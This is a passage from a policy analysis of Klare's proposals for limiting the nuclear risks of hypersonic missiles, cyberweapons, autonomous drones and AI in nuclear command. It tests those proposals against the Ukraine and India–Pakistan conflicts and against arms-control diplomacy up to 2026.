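*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, reports a survey in which 25 experts from several regions rated the impact of five technologies on strategic stability from 1 to 5. The results roughly indicate which technologies specialists consider most dangerous. The figures below are the shares who answered 4 or 5 for three of the military tasks in the survey.

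| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Cyber | AI | Space systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First strike on nuclear forces | 68% | 24% | 24% | 62% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 81% | 42% | 85% |
| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 42% | 19% |

The experts broadly agree with Klare about what each technology threatens. They also rate space systems, which Klare left out, at or near the top in two of the three tasks. The survey had no separate category for autonomous weapons.

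Agreement among 25 specialists is weak evidence that they are right, because they read the same literature as Klare. Ellison and colleagues explain the high score for hypersonic missiles partly by saying that the missiles shorten warning times, but Tracy and Wright's calculations contradict this for flights between continents. A figure such as 81% also cannot come from 25 answers, so some experts probably skipped questions, which makes the sample even smaller.

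### Attacks on Russia's nuclear forces

The war in Ukraine has tested the first part of Klare's chain in practice. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later they attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Both were the same kind of entangled radar as in the example of Blue and Red. Ukrainian officials said Russia also used the radars to monitor Ukraine's military activity, but American officials doubted that the radars played any part in the war and told Kyiv they were worried about the attacks.

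The drone strikes on Russia's nuclear warning system may have met one of its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia's published policy of 2020 allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical military sites if their loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia certainly noticed the strikes, but there is no public sign that it mistook them for the start of a nuclear attack, and it did not reply with nuclear weapons. It had good reasons to stay calm, because the drones were slow, the attacker had no nuclear weapons, and Russia's other radars and its satellites could still show that no missiles were coming.

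On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack nuclear-capable bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia. The bombers fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine and would also carry nuclear weapons in a war with the United States. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. Russia retaliated with a heavy conventional bombardment of Ukrainian cities.

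This attack also included part of Klare's scenario about drones that lose contact with their operators. Ukraine's security service said that when some of the drones lost their signal, AI guided them along a planned route to their targets. But people had chosen those targets and ordered the attack, so the drones did not start an unintended fight. Russia also did not have to fear losing its ability to retaliate, because most of its long-range nuclear warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the drones did not hit.

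### Missiles that might be nuclear

Since March 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine with the Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Every launch could have been mistaken for a nuclear attack, but no government is known to have made that mistake. After many conventional strikes, observers have come to expect conventional warheads. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so any nuclear reply would have had to come from NATO countries, which were not under attack.

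The Oreshnik was a harder test because nobody had seen it in combat. It is a ballistic missile that can carry several warheads, conventional or nuclear, and reach most of Europe. Russia first used it on 21 November 2024, against Dnipro. The Pentagon said Moscow had notified the United States shortly beforehand through channels meant to reduce nuclear risks, and the Kremlin's spokesman said the warning went out 30 minutes before the launch. In January 2026, Russia fired another at the Lviv region, which borders Poland.

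The 2024 notice shows that rivals can deal with warhead ambiguity even during a war. It worked because Russia wanted to send a threatening message and lost nothing by giving notice. A country planning the kind of strike Klare fears most, a surprise attack to destroy an enemy's radars or command posts, would have much less reason to give a warning.

### India and Pakistan

Unlike the Ukrainian cases, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 involved direct combat between two nuclear powers. India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire over four days. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the fighting escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

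One of the bases India hit, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so Pakistan might have read the strike as a threat to its nuclear command. Pakistan also threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack. News reports said its leaders had called a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but the defence minister denied that any meeting had taken place. Pakistan responded with conventional weapons, and both sides accepted a ceasefire on 10 May.

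This conflict included both the conventional attack and the rapid escalation in Klare's scenarios. It is unclear whether Pakistan's leaders feared for their nuclear forces, but they did not use them. The case is stronger evidence than the Ukrainian ones because both sides had nuclear weapons. But the fighting was short and did not include a sustained campaign against either country's nuclear forces.

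### How much the cases prove

There is the least evidence about cyberattacks. Ellison and colleagues list a March 2024 incident in which Iranian hackers broke into a computer network connected to an Israeli nuclear facility and leaked documents, but did not reach the systems that run the facility. The United States has acknowledged using cyber operations against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026, neither of which has nuclear weapons, according to the *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. No cyberattack is publicly known to have disabled a nuclear power's NC3 during a war, so the scenario Klare considers possibly the most dangerous remains untested outside a wargame.

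The *Introduction* concludes that the use of emerging technologies in Ukraine has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. It also describes a serious nuclear scare in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were losing ground in a conventional war and the Biden administration feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The administration was worried about a deliberate decision, not about escalation caused by a misunderstood drone or missile.

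These cases are strong evidence that an attack on a nuclear-related target does not automatically bring a nuclear reply, but much weaker evidence that such attacks are safe. If we treat the two radar attacks, the raid on the bombers and the strikes on Pakistan's air bases as four independent trials with the same risk, the lack of a nuclear reply rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 53% per attack. A 5% risk per attack would be very dangerous, yet four attacks would still pass without a nuclear reply about 81% of the time.

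A war between the United States and Russia or China would also differ from all four cases in ways that raise the risk. The attacker could destroy many radars and command posts at once, and the victim would know that nuclear missiles might follow within minutes. Russia could treat a few Ukrainian drones as a conventional attack partly because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

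## The restraints it proposed and what governments have done

### Five steps in place of one treaty

Klare doubts that any single treaty could restrain all four technologies, because they are too varied and complex. Inspectors cannot count copies of malicious code as they count missiles, and a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. He proposes a "framework strategy" that starts with measures governments could take now and works up to binding treaties.

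Klare first proposes awareness-building, or teaching officials and the public about the dangers. His main model is three conferences on new weapons that the German foreign ministry held between 2019 and 2021. He also wants Congress to hold hearings.

Klare next proposes informal talks among experts from rival countries. In Track 2 diplomacy, the experts meet without their governments, and in Track 1.5 diplomacy, former officials and others with government ties join them. Pugwash, which has brought scientists from rival countries together since the Cold War, held such a meeting on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019.

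Governments could also act alone or with like-minded states. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, though Klare complains that its 2022 plan for applying these principles mostly repeated them. In October 2022, 70 countries, including the United States, called at the UN for "appropriate rules and measures" on autonomous weapons.

Strategic stability talks would bring together officials, military officers and technical experts from the major powers to learn how the others see the risks. Participants could agree on confidence-building measures as simple as a shared dictionary of terms. Klare's final step is formal agreements, which could start non-binding and become binding as trust grows.

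Klare expects each step to make the next one easier, because officials who understand the dangers should be more willing to accept limits. Recent history gives some reason to doubt this. In September 2021 the United States and Russia understood the subject well enough to agree to set up a working group on weapons and actions "with strategic effects", but it never met because President Biden suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

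Klare prioritizes three binding rules. States would agree not to attack one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems with cyberweapons or missiles, and not to send swarms of drones against second-strike forces. They would also strictly limit automated systems that advise commanders, and keep those systems under ultimate human control.

The bans on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and second-strike forces would let states keep the weapons that could carry out such attacks. Governments might accept that more readily than disarmament, but a state could break its promise without warning in the first minutes of a war. Klare also fears that states will raise their alert levels because of what a rival's swarms might do. The rival's promise not to use them would reassure those states only if they believed it.

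### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. Its members can add a protocol on a new type of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

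Klare reported that Russia and the United States had blocked a binding protocol, and he described two ways around their opposition. The UN General Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote, much as it did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Alternatively, states could sign a political declaration with a non-binding code of conduct, which France and Germany had suggested. The code would make humans responsible for the weapons at all times and require that they be able to disable any that malfunctioned.

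The convention's members met for a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of that year, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban. The convention has 128 members.

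The conference's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not start negotiations or commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

Løvold (2026) gives a more detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, a legal group that favours a treaty. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later both were gone. Members had already dropped the demand that the result be binding, hoping to win over Russia and the United States.

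The treaty's supporters can still pursue it through the General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out of this treaty too.

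Non-binding measures have made little more progress than binding ones. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The director of the Arms Control Association said in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), that diplomacy to promote the declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration.

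Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to prevent nuclear war, because the campaign for one is mainly about protecting civilians. A rule requiring human control would keep the drone in Klare's example from firing on its own after it loses radio contact. But it would not stop an admiral from ordering a swarm to hunt submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because a human would have given the order and the submarines are lawful targets in war.

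### Hypersonic missiles

Klare suggests a moratorium on flight tests of hypersonic weapons, which would give governments time to devise permanent limits while the technology was still unproven. But by his own account, Russia had the Kinzhal in service by 2018 and had deployed Avangard in 2019, and China may have deployed the DF-17 in 2020. The United States had not yet fielded any of its new hypersonic weapons. A moratorium in 2023 would have stopped American programmes before they produced a weapon and left Russia and China with theirs, so the United States had little reason to agree.

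Klare also suggests banning certain types, such as ground-launched missiles within set ranges. The model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which covered ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The table shows how such a ban would affect four Russian and Chinese weapons, based on his figures.

| Missile | Launched from | Range (km) | Banned under the 1987 limits? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Intercontinental missile | 6,000 | No |
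| Kinzhal (Russia) | Aircraft | 2,000 | No |
| Tsirkon (Russia) | Ship | 500–1,000 | No |
| DF-17 (China) | Road vehicle | 1,800–2,500 | Yes |

China would almost certainly refuse, because it would lose the DF-17 while Russia would keep all three of its missiles. A ban that also covered missiles launched from aircraft and ships would be fairer, but it would also prohibit most of the American programmes.

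Another option is to cap the number of deployed hypersonic missiles. Klare writes that a low enough cap would "eliminate fears of a disarming first strike". It might reduce those fears, but it would not limit ordinary ballistic missiles, which can reach many of the same targets just as quickly.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped a few hypersonic weapons because it counted intercontinental missiles that carried gliders. Klare hoped for a successor that might cover more of them, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) assign Russia most of the responsibility. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) criticizes the Trump administration for promising a "new era" of arms control among several powers but failing, as of September, to engage constructively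 with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. A moratorium, a range limit or a cap would require such talks.

As a simpler start, Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. The United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550, including silos it has not yet filled, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Countries could check much of this by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. But the freeze would let China fill its empty silos, and it would not cover regional weapons such as the Kinzhal and the DF-17, which worry Klare most.

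States could deal with warhead ambiguity on their own by signalling that a missile carries a conventional warhead. Klare does not explain how they would make the signal believable. A country about to launch a nuclear surprise attack would send the same signal, so the defender would need earlier proof, such as inspections showing that a missile base stored no nuclear warheads. The signal would also not resolve target ambiguity.

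The United States could carry out one of Klare's proposals without another country's agreement. He wants Congress to ask, before it approves full funding for the missiles, what they are for and whether something less dangerous could serve the same purpose.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Klare suggests that the leaders of the major nuclear powers promise in a joint statement not to attack one another's NC3 with cyberweapons. Inspectors could not verify this in the usual way because they have no means of finding every cyberweapon a country has. Klare quotes Acton's reply that the promise would still be "enforceable", since each state could detect an intrusion into its own networks and retaliate.

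Fear of retaliation deters an attacker only if the penalty they expect, multiplied by their estimate of the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from attacking. If they put that chance at one in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. That may be possible in peacetime, when planting malicious code brings no immediate benefit and exposure could do the attacker serious harm. In the first hours of a war, blinding the enemy is worth far more, and the two sides are already attacking each other, so there is less further punishment to threaten. Acton's argument is weakest at this point, which Klare considers the most dangerous moment for such an attack.

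Detecting an intrusion also reveals little about the intruder's intent, as Bugos points out. If the promise allowed spying, a state that found foreign code in its warning system could not tell whether the other side had broken the promise. If the promise banned spying too, governments would probably break it, because they badly want to know about each other's nuclear forces. A state that retaliated in kind would be attacking the other side's NC3, which is what the promise was meant to prevent. It could instead respond with sanctions or public exposure, but those are weak threats during a war.

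The promise would still give officials who oppose a risky operation a clear rule to cite, and it might deter some peacetime intrusions. But it could backfire, because a state that discovered an intrusion during a crisis might take the broken promise as a sign that war was coming.

Acton also wants governments to separate their nuclear and conventional command networks. Without this separation, the promise would work less well, because a state could protect its conventional command system by running nuclear orders through it, which would increase entanglement. The United States has been moving in the opposite direction. In October 2024 the commander of its nuclear forces said AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Kimball.

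Acton's third idea is a "risk-averse" cyber policy with barriers against unintended attacks on NC3. A government could adopt it without having to trust any other. One barrier would be to require a senior official to approve any operation against a network that might carry nuclear orders. This would help most in the scenario where Blue breaks into Red's network without knowing its nuclear role. But the official would have to know what the network carried, and Red has strong reason to keep that secret.

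A hotline would help after a mistake, because Red could ask Blue about an intrusion before acting on its fears. Red might not believe the answer, but the call could still allow more time. Bugos lists crisis communication systems among the measures governments could achieve within five years.

### Human control of nuclear launches

Klare's proposals for nuclear command have had the most success, at least in public statements. The AI commission recommended in 2021 that the United States declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet lists none from Israel or North Korea.

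The best-known statement came in November 2024, when Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan cites it as evidence of a growing international consensus. Congress took a similar position in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This policy is weaker than a ban on particular uses of AI.

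The statements differ in how much they cover.

| Country | Source | What humans control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on use |
| China | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
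| Russia | Report to the 2026 conference | Humans play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Decisions on use |

The word "informing" matters because Klare and Shanahan worry about machines that shape what leaders believe. A president who orders a strike because a computer wrongly reported an attack would still meet the Biden–Xi statement's standard of human control.

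Even the American promise to keep a human in the loop may not restrict much. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, where it helps interpret "vast data streams". Two months later the Trump administration repeated the promise. Both statements can be true if an officer who reads a summary written by AI counts as a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have agreed on no definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

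The first version of the United States' 2023 political declaration said states should keep human control over all actions critical to nuclear use, as the Washington Examiner reported at the time in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The current version omits that language, according to Kimball.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their NC3 will stay under human control, and that AI in those systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions do not bind governments. A year earlier, Russia had argued against detailed language on military AI in general, saying that agreements should not use terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is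 partly right, but the terms will stay vague for as long as governments refuse to negotiate their meaning.

Researchers have started to ask for more than keeping a human in the loop. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that no governance framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear systems. It suggested that governments work out exactly how much human control they need and set clear red lines.

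The AI commission's "automated escalation tripwires," one attempt to be more precise, would stop a system from escalating a conflict in certain scenarios until a human stepped in. Scharre compares them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far too fast. But an exchange can stop every trader at once, while each army would have to install its own tripwires and trust its rival to do the same. Each army would also have to decide what should set them off. A rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon is the easiest case, because no major power says it wants machines to do that. A rule against automatically moving forces or raising an alert would do more to prevent a flash war, but commanders would be more reluctant to accept it.

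### Later proposals

In her companion report, published three months after Klare's, Bugos put many of the same measures on a timetable. She thought definitions, norms, unilateral declarations and confidence-building measures were achievable within about five years. More formal arrangements could follow within ten years or later, and unlike the treaties Klare hopes for, they would not have to be legally binding. By late 2026 governments had made the most progress on unilateral declarations, as the statements on human control show, and little on shared definitions.

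Bugos also organized the risks differently from Klare, who devotes a chapter to each technology. Her workshops identified four dangers that several technologies share: faster conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. This grouping makes it easier to see why a hotline could be useful whether a crisis started with a missile or with malicious code.

The Arms Control Association's 2026 proposals concentrate on AI, and neither of Kimball's two texts mentions hypersonic missiles. Kimball wants governments to keep the AI that helps detect attacks physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons, stop using AI to choose nuclear targets, and report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. In September, Kimball added a call for independent audits.

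Physical separation would prevent a faulty program from launching a missile, but the program could still give a president bad advice. Reports and audits could address that problem by showing how much officers rely on AI and how often it is wrong. But governments would have to show outsiders some of their most secret systems, and engineers could change the software after the auditors left.

Kimball's most ambitious proposals would have nuclear powers give up plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. This would affect the decision to fire, the step on which Klare's scenarios most depend. If Red's leaders planned to wait until they were certain that a nuclear attack had taken place, a destroyed radar or a hacked network would put much less pressure on them to launch within minutes, whichever technology Blue had used. But to wait,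 they would need to trust that enough of their weapons would survive.

The major powers show little interest in negotiating on any of this. The 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. According to Kimball, the five recognized nuclear powers insisted on removing language that would have committed them even to "urgent" discussions on disarmament.
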